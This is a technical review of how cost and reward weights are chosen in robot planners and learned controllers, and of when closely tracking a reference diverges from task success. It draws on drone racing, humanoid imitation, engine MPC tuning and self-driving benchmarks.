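The cost is zero while the error $e$ stays inside the zone and grows quadratically beyond it. If the zone extended 10 cm in one direction, a foot 12 cm off in that direction would add 0.006 to the cost, compared with 0.216 without the zone. The zone is widest along the ramp, where the feet need the most freedom. In the resulting motions for a 10 kg box, the feet were 19 cm farther from the box on a 15° ramp than on level ground.

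### Weights over time

The planner can also weight the same error differently at different steps of the horizon. If late steps have heavy weights, the plan can leave the reference early on, as long as it comes back. Heavy weights on early steps push the planner to correct errors immediately and make it rely less on distant predictions, which are usually the least accurate. *GRASP* counts the last state of each planning window twice, because an error there carries over into the next window.

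Agrawal and colleagues found that whether to give later or earlier states more weight depends on the task. Their planner used a learned model and a five-step horizon, and measured the distance to a goal instead of to an expert's path. On two navigation tasks, planning improved when the weight doubled at each step, which puts 52% of the total weight on the last state. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, planning improved when the weight halved at each step. They give no figures for these comparisons and leave the best choice of weights to future work.

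### Widths in bounded rewards

The bounded rewards used to train policies also give each tracked quantity a weight $c$, so the quantity contributes $c\exp(-e^2/\sigma^2)$ to the reward. Close to the reference, this is equivalent to a state weight of $c/\sigma^2$. But $c$ also limits how much reward the policy can lose by failing to track the quantity, and a squared cost has no such limit.

Tsai and colleagues' settings show the difference. Their reward gives joint orientations a weight of 0.65 and the positions of hands and feet a weight of 0.15, but it multiplies the squared error by 2 for the joints and by 40 for the hands and feet (this multiplier is $1/\sigma^2$). Close to the reference, turning one joint by 0.1 radians loses about 0.013 of reward, while moving one hand by 10 cm loses about 0.050, almost four times as much. Far from the reference, failing to track the joints can lose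 up to 0.65, compared with 0.15 for the hands and feet.

Bounded rewards also change how the policy resolves conflicts between targets. Suppose two targets for the same control are 30 cm apart, each with $c=1$ and $\sigma=12$ cm. A squared cost with equal weights puts the robot halfway between them. With bounded rewards, the halfway point earns 0.42 in total, while matching either target exactly earns 1.00, so the policy should pick one. The halfway point is best only if the targets are within about $1.4\sigma$ of each other, here 17 cm. If the width is narrow, a policy may therefore neglect the box to keep a perfect posture.

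Designers disagree widely about the right width. Lee and colleagues trained policies for the same Unitree G1 with two existing tracking methods, one using a width of 0.1 m for body position and the other 0.3 m. A single body part that is 10 cm off gets 37% of the maximum in the first and 89% in the second. At 30 cm, the figures are about 0.01% and 37%. The methods differed in many other ways and were used in different experiments, so their results don't show which width is better.

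### Ending an episode early

Training episodes for learned policies often end as soon as the error passes a threshold. The policy then loses all the reward it could still have earned, so the threshold acts like a very large weight on the error once the error exceeds it. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Lee and colleagues use, a policy that earns 1 per step can lose up to about 100. This works because the tracking rewards are positive. If the policy received only squared penalties, ending the episode early would spare it further penalties, and it might learn to fail early.

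Zhuang and colleagues end an episode when the torso's height or tilt, or the box's position or orientation, strays too far from the reference, but they don't publish the thresholds. They also end it when anything other than a hand touches the box. Their reward penalises unwanted contact with a weight of 0.1, but they say the reward alone doesn't reliably stop the robot from pushing with a knee or shoulder.

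Early termination also keeps the policy from spending its training far from the reference, where a bounded reward gives almost no signal. Peng (2025) compared motion-imitation methods in the software package *MimicKit* with termination on pose error switched off, so an episode ended only if the simulated humanoid touched the ground in the wrong way. A method with hand-set reward weights tracked walking with an average error of 0.9 cm over five training runs. For a cartwheel, its average error was 14.4 cm with a standard deviation of 15.3 cm, so some runs did far worse than others with identical weights. Peng reports that ending episodes on pose error generally makes tracking much more accurate and consistent, but gives figures only for the runs without it.

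Researchers also use error thresholds to judge the finished policy, and a loose threshold can hide most of the difference between two controllers. Lee and colleagues compared G1 policies trained on 2.4 hours of motion capture with policies trained on their own 73 hours of data, testing both on motions taken from new videos. The success rates were 78.2% and 93.7%, respectively, with a threshold of 0.5 m, and 28.4% and 82.9% with a threshold of 0.15 m.

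## How are the weights chosen, and what are they tuned to?

Engineers often choose weights by watching what the robot does and adjusting them. Software can automate this in several ways, but every method needs an outer criterion, which is a measure of whether one set of weights is better than another. The planner minimises its own cost for the given weights, and the tuner changes the weights to improve the outer criterion.

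The choice of criterion can matter more than the search method. Tuning to task success can correct a poor proxy, and sometimes a wrong model too, while tuning to tracking error only optimises the proxy further. In the earlier car example, the best speed under the wrong model is 13 m/s, the true best speed is 10 m/s, and the expert drove at 8 m/s. If $w$ is tuned to reduce the real task loss, the search stops at $w=1.5$, where the car drives at 10 m/s. If $w$ is tuned to reduce the distance from the expert, every increase in $w$ improves the score, so the speed approaches 8 m/s however good the search is.

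### Tuning by hand

An engineer who tunes by hand runs the controller, looks for the worst fault, and changes the weight that seems responsible. Finding that weight is the hard part. Barron and Zhang (2025) write in *Interpreting and Improving Optimal Control Problems with Directional Corrections* that a practical cost can have dozens or even hundreds of terms. Their example, a simulated wheeled robot, has nine. The weights include 0.1 on jerky motion, 10 on speed, 100 on staying on the path, and 1,000 on avoiding obstacles. All nine are powers of ten, so they set the order of importance but not the finer trade-offs.

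A fault can be caused by a term that is small or zero when the fault occurs, so the common shortcut of blaming the largest term can fail. In an example from Barron and Zhang, a robot slowed down on a curved path where it should have driven at 10 m/s. One second into the plan, the speed and path terms were the largest, and the obstacle term was zero. But the robot had slowed because of an obstacle it would reach almost four seconds later. The speed term was large because the robot had already slowed down, so lowering that term's weight would probably have slowed the robot further.

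Size is a poor guide because the best plan is the point where the slopes of all the weighted terms cancel. A term can be close to zero and still have a steep slope. Barron and Zhang therefore give each term a score for how it pushes the plan:

$$s_i=a^\top\big(-w_iF\,\nabla\ell_i\big)$$

Here $a$ is the change the engineer wants, such as a higher speed at step 10, and $\nabla\ell_i$ is the slope of term $i$ with respect to all the controls. The matrix $F$ converts a small change in the controls into a change in the whole plan. A positive score means the term pushes the plan in the wanted direction, so its weight should go up. In the example, the obstacle term had the lowest score, and the robot sped up when they removed it.

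For linear systems, it has been proven that raising the weight of a term with a positive score makes some plan in the wanted direction better than the old plan. The proof doesn't guarantee that the new best plan lies in that direction, though it reportedly does in practice.

### Searching without slopes

A black-box search treats the robot and its planner as a single function that takes in weights and returns a score. Maass, Manzie and colleagues (2021), in *Zeroth-order optimisation on subsets of symmetric matrices with application to MPC tuning*, used one on a real diesel engine at a Toyota test centre. The MPC controller adjusts a throttle and two other actuators so that the intake pressure and the share of recirculated exhaust gas follow reference values. Their search works as follows:

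1. Run the engine through a fixed driving test with the current weights and record the tracking error.
2. Shift the weight matrices slightly in a random direction and run the same test again.
3. Move the weights along that direction if the error fell, or the opposite way if it rose, by an amount proportional to the change.
4. If the new matrices would reward any combination of errors instead of penalizing it, move them to the nearest matrices that don't. Then return to step 1.

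The engine switches between twelve controllers depending on speed and fuel rate. Maass and colleagues tuned three of them, each on a different driving test. The tracking error fell by 16.2% and 22.7% for two controllers after eleven rounds, and by 7.7% for the third after eight. For the controller that improved most, the diagonal control weights changed by less than 2%, while the weight on exhaust pressure rose from 0.01 to 0.027. This controller tracked the recirculated gas slightly worse for about ten seconds of its test, which the overall score did not show. They measured each improvement on the same test they had used for tuning, so it may be smaller on other drives.

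They also compared search methods in simulation, with eleven weights and 100 runs per method. Particle swarm optimisation moves a population of candidate weights at once. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to past scores and uses it to choose the next weights to test.

| Search method | Average tracking error reached | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 0.0472 | 199 |
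| Bayesian optimisation | 0.0477 | 22 |
| Random search of Maass and colleagues | 0.0496 | 20 |

Maass and colleagues' method had an average error 4% higher than that of Bayesian optimisation, though they describe the errors as similar, and its results varied about ten times as much from run to run. Its advantage is that it can tune full matrices, including off-diagonal entries. They had found demonstrations of Bayesian tuning of MPC only for diagonal matrices.

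The method also has a guarantee, but it has little bearing on these results. With the settings from the engine test, which ran for eight rounds, the formula for the number of rounds needed gives more than 15 trillion. The formula also assumes that the outer criterion is convex in the weights.

The outer criterion in all these tests is tracking error, measured on the real engine. The search can therefore find weights that compensate for a wrong model or for effects the planner leaves out, which is also why it doesn't simply raise every state weight. But tracking error doesn't measure whether the reference itself is good. People want an engine to burn little fuel, emit little pollution and respond quickly, and the score includes none of these. If a reference pressure wastes fuel, better tuning makes the engine follow that pressure more closely, and the fuel is still wasted.

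### Differentiating through the planner

A black-box search needs many tests because each one yields a single number. If the tuner can calculate how the plan changes with each weight, one plan is enough to work out whether to raise or lower each weight.

The calculation uses the fact that the slope of the planner's cost is zero at the best plan. For the car, this means

$$(x-13)+w(x-8)=0$$

When $w$ changes slightly, $x$ has to change so that the equation still holds, which gives

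$$\frac{dx}{dw}=-\frac{x-8}{1+w}$$

At $w=1$ the planner chooses 10.5 m/s, and the derivative of that speed with respect to $w$ is −1.25. The real task loss is $(x-10)^2$, so its slope with respect to $w$ is $2\times0.5\times(-1.25)=-1.25$, and the tuner should raise the weight. The slope reaches zero at $w=1.5$. If the outer criterion is instead the tracking error $(x-8)^2$, the slope is −6.25 at $w=1$ and stays negative at every finite weight.

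*Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (Amos, Jimenez and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to whole MPC problems, learning both costs and models from demonstrations. The method differentiates the planner's solution once it has converged. Sampling planners need a different approach. In the cross-entropy method, a small change in a weight usually either leaves the set of best samples unchanged or changes it abruptly, so there is no useful gradient.

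*Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation* solves this by averaging all the samples, as MPPI does. The average changes smoothly, so the tuner can trace a weight's effect through all five rounds of planning. A neural network uses recent camera images to set two weights for the current scene, one on distance to the goal and one on collision risk. During training, the outer criterion has two parts, the difference between the planner's path and the expert's, and the predicted collision risk, which has ten times the coefficient. The planner's own cost has no tracking term, so the expert affects the plan only through what the network has learned.

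Including collision risk means the network needn't reproduce an expert path that passes too close to an obstacle. The researchers also trained the collision model beforehand and froze it, so that later training couldn't lower the predicted risk by changing the model instead of making the motion safer.

On a real wheeled robot, with 30 runs in each of three environments, this planner collided in 7%, 3% and 0% of runs. An earlier planner that needs extensive manual tuning collided in 37%, 23% and 70%, and drove at less than half the speed. The improvement isn't due to the learned weights alone, because the new collision model also keeps track of obstacles that have left the camera's view.

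The ablation provides a little more evidence about the weights. After replacing the learned starting plan with zeros, the researchers added random noise to the learned weights and to the temperature, which sets how strongly the average favours low-cost samples. Performance fell further. But if $J$ is the cost of a sample and $\eta$ the temperature, the sample's influence is proportional to $\exp(-J/\eta)$, so doubling both weights has the same effect as halving the temperature. Noise in the temperature alone could therefore have caused some or all of the further drop. An engineer would also want to know how the learned weights compare with weights that someone had tuned carefully for the same planner, but the test compares them only with randomly disturbed ones.

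### Learning from corrections

Barron and Zhang turn corrections such as "faster here" or "further to the left" into weights. Someone who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to give these corrections, which are easier to provide than a full trajectory because they give a direction but no amount.

The method starts with equal weights and computes a plan. It then collects corrections and computes the score $s_i$ for each cost term at each step of the horizon. It chooses new weights that make as many scores as possible slightly positive, replans, and repeats until no corrections remain. The weights must add up to a fixed total, since only their ratios affect the plan. They also can't increase from one step of the horizon to the next, which keeps distant events from dominating.

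In one simulation, the robot had to stay one second behind another vehicle driving at a steady 10 m/s. The predictions were correct for the first second and then wrongly showed the vehicle braking. The robot's speed target was also wrong, at 8 m/s. Whenever the gap was off by more than 0.1 m, the software generated a correction. After 30 rounds, the error was below 0.15 m. The learned weights on the gap and relative speed were high for the first second of the plan and then dropped quickly, so the false part of the prediction had little effect on the plan.

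This is the clearest case here of tuning that corrects both a wrong model and a wrong target. It works because the outer criterion uses the actual gap. The logic is the same as in Gros and Zanon's theorem, where a changed cost makes up for a wrong model. The rule that weights can't increase over the prediction horizon helped because it suits predictions that get worse with time. If the first second of the prediction had been wrong and the rest correct, the rule would have excluded the best solution.

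The software derived the corrections in these tuning tests from written requirements, and no person gave any. Real users may contradict themselves or ask for something the robot can't do. The method partly allows for this by penalizing disagreement with a correction instead of forbidding it.

### Inferring weights from a demonstration

Inverse optimal control starts from the assumption that the expert was already minimising a weighted cost. The engineer lists the possible terms, such as time, effort and distance from obstacles, and looks for weights under which the demonstration would be the best plan. Since the slopes must cancel at the best plan, the weights have to satisfy

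$$\sum_i w_i\nabla\ell_i=0,\qquad w_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

with all slopes taken at the demonstrated motion. The last condition only fixes the scale.

If the weights are right, the planner can compute what the expert would have done in a new situation. But several weightings often explain the same demonstration.

Suppose a driver takes a corner at 8 m/s. Saving time favours 12 m/s, passenger comfort favours 6, and saving the tyres favours 4, each with a squared cost. The slopes cancel if

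$$-4w_{\text{time}}+2w_{\text{comfort}}+4w_{\text{tyres}}=0$$

| Time | Comfort | Tyres | Speed with a passenger | Speed with no passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 8 m/s | 12 m/s |
| 5/12 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 8 m/s | 9 m/s |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 8 m/s | 8 m/s |

All three rows reproduce the demonstration perfectly, and so does every mixture of them. They give different results only when the passenger gets out and the comfort term disappears. One drive without a passenger would therefore distinguish between them, while a hundred more demonstrations of the same driver taking the same corner would not. Inferring weights requires demonstrations in different situations more than it requires many demonstrations.

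Even when the answer is unique, it can be sensitive to small errors. If time and comfort are the only terms, the ratio of comfort to time is $(12-x)/(x-6)$, which is 2 at 8 m/s. Measuring the speed 0.5 m/s too high gives an inferred ratio of 1.4, and measuring it 0.5 m/s too low gives 3.

Assuming that the expert was optimal causes a further problem. A driver who brakes early because a hedge hides the road will appear to care a great deal about comfort. Similarly, a person pushing a box may lean at a certain angle because of their leg length, and a method that uses the robot's body as its model will treat the lean as a preference. The outer criterion here measures how well the weights reproduce the demonstration, so it does not detect either mistake.

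Barron and Zhang mention that demonstrations can be expensive to collect and, for a robot with many joints, unnatural to give. Asking people which of two trajectories they prefer avoids these problems, but the trajectories must be comparable, and a self-driving car can't drive through the same traffic twice.

### Learning the cost adversarially

Adversarial imitation drops the list of terms and learns the cost as a neural network, called a discriminator. Engineers train the discriminator to distinguish the robot's behaviour from the expert's, and reward the robot for behaviour that the discriminator can't tell from the expert's. The robot and the discriminator improve in turn. In *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), a planner chooses the robot's actions using the cost while that cost is still being learned. The demonstrations don't need to include the expert's actions,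 only observations.

*Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators* (2025) uses the idea to replace hand-set tracking weights, though it trains policies for simulated characters and involves no planner. Its discriminator receives the differences between the character's state and the reference. The only example of expert behaviour is a list of zeros, which represents perfect tracking, and the discriminator learns which combinations of errors distinguish the character's current motion from that ideal. Once the policy has almost removed one error, that error no longer helps tell the two apart, so the discriminator relies on the errors that remain. The weights therefore adapt during training and from one motion to the next.

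The characters learned acrobatic motions about as well as with leading tracking methods that use hand-designed rewards, so the main gain is less manual work. That saving can be considerable, because weights that suit one motion may fail on another, as with Peng's cartwheel. But the outer criterion is still closeness to the expert, so if the reference hands stop short of the box, a discriminator whose ideal is zero error will reward a policy whose hands stop short too.

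### Learning which state variables matter

*SWIM* (Hu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) learns state weights for planning from recorded behaviour, without reward or success labels. The planner takes camera images as input, predicts the result of its actions with a learned world model, and measures the distance from the predicted final state to a goal image. The weights don't belong to a tracking term, because no reference trajectory connects the start to the goal.

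The weights are used earlier, to train the world model. Hu and colleagues want two images to be far apart in the model's internal description when the physical situations differ in ways that matter. They use two stages:

1. They train a network to predict the recorded action from the current state and the change in state that followed. The network multiplies the change in each variable by an adjustable number between 0 and 1, called a gate, and a penalty pushes all gates towards zero. Variables whose changes help to predict the action keep larger gates.
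2. They fix the gates $g_k$ and define the distance between two states as $\sum_k g_k(q_k-q'_k)^2$, where each variable $q_k$ has been rescaled by its usual variation. They then train the world model so that its internal distances correlate with these.

The tests used five simulated robot-arm tasks with 22 to 37 state variables. With the default settings, the two versions of the method raised average success by 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points compared with equal weights. The gains were small but consistent, with both versions beating equal weights in all five training runs.

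Hu and colleagues also report the best penalty setting for each task, which gives gains of 1.0 to 6.0 points with the cross-entropy method. Picking the best of several settings inflates these gains. The largest came on a task with a drawer, a window and buttons, where success rose from 33.4% to 39.4%. With an improved version of the cross-entropy method, the gain on that task was only 0.7 points.

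The outer criterion for the gates is how well they help predict actions, which is itself a proxy. A variable gets a large gate if it helps predict the arm's actions, whether or not the task depends on it. In the task of moving a single block, five variables kept a gate of at least 0.5 under the stronger default penalty. Three describe joints of the arm, one is the gripper's height, and only one describes the block. Hu and colleagues prove a bound on the planner's loss that includes the gap between the learned weights and the true task weights, but training does not guarantee that this gap shrinks.

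Their side experiments suggest that success on the single-block task doesn't depend much on the exact weights. When they removed parts of the training objective, the number of variables with a gate of at least 0.5 ranged from 0 to 20 out of 22, while success stayed between 75.5% and 77.0%. That range overstates how much the weights differed, because only the gates' relative sizes affect the world model. In another test, they added 26 irrelevant variables from a different task. Success fell from 75.5% to 74.2% with equal weights, and was 74.5% or 75.2% with learned weights, depending on the penalty. Each figure comes from one training run and 600 attempts, so the sampling error is nearly 2 points, too large to rank the versions. The tests also don't show that a planner with a tracking term would be equally insensitive to the weights, because there the weights directly affect each plan's score.

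Learning the weights also takes a lot of data. Hu and colleagues ranked the variables using smaller samples and compared each ranking with the one from all 2,000 recorded trajectories. With 25 trajectories, the rank correlation was 0.69 under a strong penalty on the gates and 0.03 under a weak one. Under both penalties, it took 1,000 trajectories to raise the correlation above 0.9.

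## When does close tracking part from success at the task?

A robot can track a reference closely and still fail at the task if the reference leaves too little room for error or suits a different situation. Suppose a drone's reference passes through a gate with 10 cm to spare on the left. Any flight that stays within 10 cm of the reference gets through. A flight that is 15 cm off gets through if the error is to the right, towards the middle of the gate, but hits the frame if the error is to the left. A quadratic tracking cost is the same in both cases, so minimising it does not favour the safe error.

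### Three objectives for a racing drone

Song and colleagues compared three controllers on the task of flying a drone through seven gates in order as fast as possible. The references were computed offline, not taken from a human pilot.

- Tracking MPC follows a minimum-time trajectory that fixes where the drone should be at every moment. Its cost contains only errors in the states and controls.
- Contouring control is a form of MPC that follows a path without fixed times and tries to get as far along it as possible.
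- A learned policy earns reward for progress towards the next gate and has no reference.

The contouring planner minimises

$$J=\sum_{k=0}^{H}\big(\|e_k\|_Q+\|\omega_k\|_R\big)-\rho\,\theta_H$$

where $e_k$ is the drone's offset from the path, $\omega_k$ is its rotation rate, and $\theta_H$ is the distance it covers along the path by the end of the horizon. The weight $\rho$ sets how much progress counts against staying on the path. A human expert has to tune this trade-off at the track, because a planner that is too aggressive flies into gates and one that is too cautious loses time.

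The learned policy's reward at each step is

$$r_k=\|g_k-p_{k-1}\|-\|g_k-p_k\|-0.01\,\|\omega_k\|$$

where $g_k$ is the centre of the next gate and $p_k$ is the drone's position. A collision costs 10 points and finishing earns 10.

All three controllers used the same simple drone model for planning or training. Song and colleagues tested them on a real drone and in simulation from 50 starting positions. The table gives success rates and average lap times.

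| Test | Tracking MPC | Contouring control | Learned policy, gate progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 44%, 4.92 s | 76%, 5.03 s | 100%, 5.14 s |
| Realistic model | 0% | 20%, 5.34 s | 100%, 5.26 s |
| Real drone | 0% | 50%, 5.54 s | 85%, 5.35 s |

Tracking MPC has the best lap time in the first row, but that average presumably covers only the 22 runs that finished. Even the nominal test included a 40 ms delay, in which a drone at 20 m/s travels 80 cm. The reference already uses full thrust, so a drone that falls behind can't catch up by adding more. The tracking controller then aims for a point further round the bend, and the quickest way there may cut the corner into a gate.

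The distance part of the gate-progress reward is $\Phi(p_k)-\Phi(p_{k-1})$, where $\Phi(p)=-\|g-p\|$ is the negative distance from position $p$ to the gate $g$. This is potential-based shaping without discounting, so unlike a tracking term, it doesn't favour a particular line between one gate and the next.

If the whole reward had this form, it would not favor fast flight. The incentive for speed comes from gate changes and discounting. When the drone passes a gate, the target switches to the next one without a penalty for the sudden increase in distance, so the drone can earn more reward by approaching the next gate. Discounting makes early progress count for more than late progress. Without discounting, progress over a 70 m lap adds up to 70 points, however long the lap takes. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and constant speed, it adds up to 25.7 points for a lap of 250 steps and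 22.2 for a lap of 300.

### Objective or optimiser?

The learned policy differed from the two planners in both its objective and its optimisation method. Training in simulation also lets researchers randomise thrust and drag, which can make a policy more robust. Song and colleagues therefore ran two more comparisons.

They first trained a policy to follow the minimum-time trajectory, with the same quadratic cost and weights as tracking MPC. MPC had the lower average tracking cost with both drone models, so learning was no better at optimising the shared objective. Both controllers still flew the optimal lap of 4.9 s with the nominal model, but both failed with the realistic model, where MPC tracked more closely and consistently than the policy.

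They then used the same learning algorithm to train one policy on tracking and another on gate progress, without randomising the drone's properties for either. Both flew well with the nominal model. With the realistic model, the tracking policy failed and the gate-progress policy passed every gate. The gate-progress policy had learned to fly closer to the middle of the gates, while the tracking policy kept to a line that ran closer to their edges.

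Song and colleagues also compared the value of different positions in front of a gate under the two objectives. With the tracking objective, the value falls with distance from the reference, whereas with the gate-progress objective, it is low near the edge of the gate, where a small disturbance could cause a crash.

This is good evidence that the objective made the difference for learned policies. It is less certain that it would do the same for planners, because nobody ran MPC on gate progress in this study. Song and colleagues say classical optimal control can't optimise that reward, which is nonlinear and nonconvex. The comparison also changes several things at once, since gate progress removes both the fixed times and the path. Contouring control removes only the fixed times. With the realistic model, it completed 20% of runs, while tracking MPC completed none. That suggests timing was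 part of the problem, but the contouring planner also used a different reference, computed from a simpler drone model.

A later experiment comes closer to the missing test. Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, gave an MPC planner and a learned policy nearly the same objective, which was to get as far as possible along the centre line without leaving the track. They used a real F1TENTH car, a small autonomous race car built for research, on a 17 m track. The learned policy averaged 5.77 s per lap over 20 laps, compared with 5.80 s for MPC and 5.94 s for an expert human driver.

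The 0.04 s difference between the two controllers is well within lap-to-lap variation. MPC also left the track less than the learned policy. This fits the view that the objective matters more than the optimiser. But no controller in the experiment tracked a reference, so the results can't show how much tracking would have hurt performance.

Czechmanowski and colleagues' car experiments do show that a progress objective isn't enough to overcome model errors. They had fitted their car model to 36 minutes of recorded driving. When they left the steering and motor delays out of the training simulator, the learned policy's average lap rose to 6.79 s. That increase is 28 times the original difference between the learned policy and MPC. Another policy, which commanded wheel speed directly instead of its rate of change, did well in simulation but couldn't complete ten real laps without crashing.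 The gate-progress policy's success with the realistic drone model therefore doesn't mean that every policy trained on progress will succeed when its model is wrong.

### When the target moves

A drone course stays in place, so a reference for it can at least describe a successful flight. In many tasks the goal changes between attempts, and a single recording contains only one of those goals.

*DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) trained policies, with no planner, that made simulated humanoids imitate motion-capture recordings. In one task, the character had to hit a target with a spinning kick. The target appeared at a random height and direction, 0.6 to 0.8 m away, and the foot had to come within 20 cm of it. In another, the character had to throw a ball at a target 2.5 to 3.5 m away, with a recorded baseball pitch as its reference.

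Peng and colleagues trained policies on imitation alone, on the task alone, and on a combined reward with a weight of 0.7 for imitation and 0.3 for the task. They tested each policy in 100 trials.

| Training reward | Kick hits target | Ball hits target |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation and task | 99% | 75% |
| Imitation only | 19% | 5% |
| Task only | 55% | 93% |

The policies trained only to imitate could hit a target only if it lay where the recorded kick or throw went. Better imitation would not have helped, because the recording does not show where the target will be next time. Adding the task reward let the policies depart from the recording when hitting the target required it.

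Adding imitation to the task reward had different effects in the two tasks. For the kick, it raised the success rate from 55% to 99%, probably because the recording helped the policy find a movement that could reach the target. For the throw, it lowered the success rate from 93% to 75%, but the policy trained without imitation ran towards the target carrying the ball instead of throwing it. The task reward depended on the ball's distance from the target, so it didn't require a throw.

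Most of the study's statistics come from a single training run per policy. The gap between 5% and 75% is too large for this to matter much, but a second run could reverse the order of two results that are closer together.

A policy can also earn some imitation reward after it has failed. Peng and colleagues describe characters that fell and then mimed the rest of the motion while lying on the ground. Ending the episode when the character falls removes this reward. Policies trained without that rule earned 36 to 38% of the maximum imitation reward on a backflip, a sideflip and a spinning kick, compared with 79 to 85% for policies trained with it.

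### Distance from a human driver's path

Research on self-driving cars has the most data on whether closeness to a human expert predicts success. In an open-loop test, researchers give a planner a recorded traffic situation and measure how far its planned path is from the one the human drove, without executing the plan. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car, so each decision affects the next situation it faces.

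The open-loop distance usually serves as a test score or as a network's training loss. It isn't a tracking term in a planner's cost, because a car in new traffic has no human path to follow. But it still measures closeness to an expert, and many designers have treated it as a measure of driving quality.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compares the two tests on 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The open-loop score measures errors in position and heading over 8 seconds. The closed-loop score covers collisions, staying on the road, progress, speed limits and comfort. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The last column shows scores in traffic that reacts to the car.

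| Planner | How it works | Closeness to human path | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned, sees only its own motion and the lane's centre line | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Simulates 15 plans and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | A hand-written rule | 38 | 77 |
| Replay of the human path | Copies the recording | 100 | 80 |

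The three planners that stay closest to the human path have the lowest driving scores. The Intelligent Driver Model, a rule more than twenty years old for following the car ahead at a safe distance, drove better than every learned planner. In one scenario, the rule chose a different lane from the human driver, so it got a poor open-loop score, but it stayed on the road. PDM-Open chose the human's lane, but its errors accumulated from one plan to the next until it left the road.

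PDM-Closed is the most similar to MPC. At each decision it combines five target speeds with three sideways positions, simulates each plan for four seconds, and scores the results for safety, progress and comfort. Its scoring is very similar to the simulator's, so some of its lead may come from optimising almost the same measure it is tested on.

Comparisons between such different planners can't show that closeness to the human path makes driving worse. Dauner and colleagues provide better evidence by changing one planner at a time. When they lowered the acceleration limit of the Intelligent Driver Model from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s², its closeness score rose from 38 to 48, but its driving score fell from 77 to 54.

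They also added a network to PDM-Closed that moved its planned path towards where a human would probably drive. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan. When the network changed only the part after that, the closeness score doubled from 42 to 84 and the driving score stayed at 92, because the car drove exactly as before. Letting the network change the whole plan raised closeness to 87 but cut the driving score to 58. The combined planner won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, whose overall score included closeness to the human path.

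Replaying the human path gives perfect closeness by definition. Replay scored 94 for driving when the other vehicles also repeated their recorded movements, but 80 when they reacted to the car. The scoring rules were the same, so the 14-point drop must come from the change in traffic. Replay doesn't reach 100 even in recorded traffic, partly because the simulator's controller sometimes drifts from its intended path.

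Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of traffic is realistic. Recorded vehicles are too aggressive because they ignore the car, and reacting vehicles are too passive. They also ran all their tests in one simulator. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives general reasons to expect a similar gap elsewhere. An open-loop test uses the situations the expert got into, not those the planner would, and it often penalises a valid alternative, such as passing on the other side.

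More recent data neither confirm nor refute the reversal that Dauner and colleagues found. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for learned driving systems. For seven systems, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and driving score on the simulator benchmark Bench2Drive. A value of −1 would mean that smaller errors always go with better driving. However, the seven pairs of numbers they print give −0.14, and leaving out the system with the largest error changes this to +0.37. Seven systems are too few to show whether there is a relationship.

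NAVSIM, another open-loop benchmark, checks whether a planned path would hit anything, leave the road or make too little progress in recorded traffic. Across eight systems, its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive driving score. Its progress measure alone had a correlation of 0.83, and its collision-avoidance measure 0.45. Measuring parts of the task predicted driving better than measuring distance from an expert, although the two analyses covered different systems and used different driving protocols.

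Even the task-based score doesn't always predict overall performance. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight systems, but it ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overly cautious driving, which Bench2Drive penalises more heavily.

Evidence also suggests that closeness to the demonstration can indicate task success when the design stays the same. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study of models from one family, trained with increasing amounts of data and computing power. As imitation loss fell, failures in closed-loop driving also fell in a regular way. The relationship did not hold across different designs. *iPad* (2025) compares 20 training checkpoints from each of two versions of one driving system and reports a negative correlation between path error and closed-loop performance. Taken literally, closer paths went with better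 driving, but the paper doesn't make the intended direction clear.

Watching the imitation loss can therefore be of some use while training one system, but distance from a human path gives a designer little reason to choose one system over another. Wang and colleagues also describe earlier work in which a small network reached top open-loop scores on another dataset using only the car's speed and acceleration. It could predict the human's path without data about the road because human drivers mostly keep doing what they are already doing.

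### Where tracking a racing line was fastest

The clearest evidence against the drone results comes from small race cars. In *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing*, Evans, Trumpp and colleagues (2024) simulated four controllers on scaled-down versions of four Formula 1 circuits. The first computes a racing line in advance and tracks it. The second uses contouring control along the centre line. The third, follow-the-gap, steers towards open space in its laser scan. The fourth is a learned policy that maps laser scans and the car's speed directly to steering and speed commands. The table gives average lap times in seconds.

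| Circuit | Racing line and tracking | Contouring control | Follow-the-gap | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 16.79 | 16.87 | 19.10 | 19.94 |
| Spain | 35.92 | 39.13 | 45.78 | 46.37 |
| Great Britain | 31.24 | 35.40 | 39.34 | 40.22 |
| Monaco | 28.08 | 31.53 | 34.99 | 34.93 |

Tracking was fastest on every circuit, and the learned policy was 19 to 29% slower. Several conditions that favoured tracking here were missing in the drone study.

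The racing line suited the conditions of the test. Evans and colleagues first found the path with the least curvature within the track, then computed the highest speed the tyres could hold at each point. Both steps used a correct map and a known friction coefficient, and the simulator gave the controllers the car's exact position. The drone's reference also came from an optimiser, but one that left out aerodynamic forces that acted on the drone in flight.

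The car also tracked a path instead of a timed trajectory. Its controller uses pure pursuit, which steers towards a point on the line some distance ahead. The speed comes from the racing line, up to a limit that depends on the steering angle. A car that falls behind therefore continues from where it is and doesn't cut a corner to catch up with a schedule. In this respect the controller is closer to contouring control than to the drone's tracking MPC, but it doesn't plan by minimising a tracking cost.

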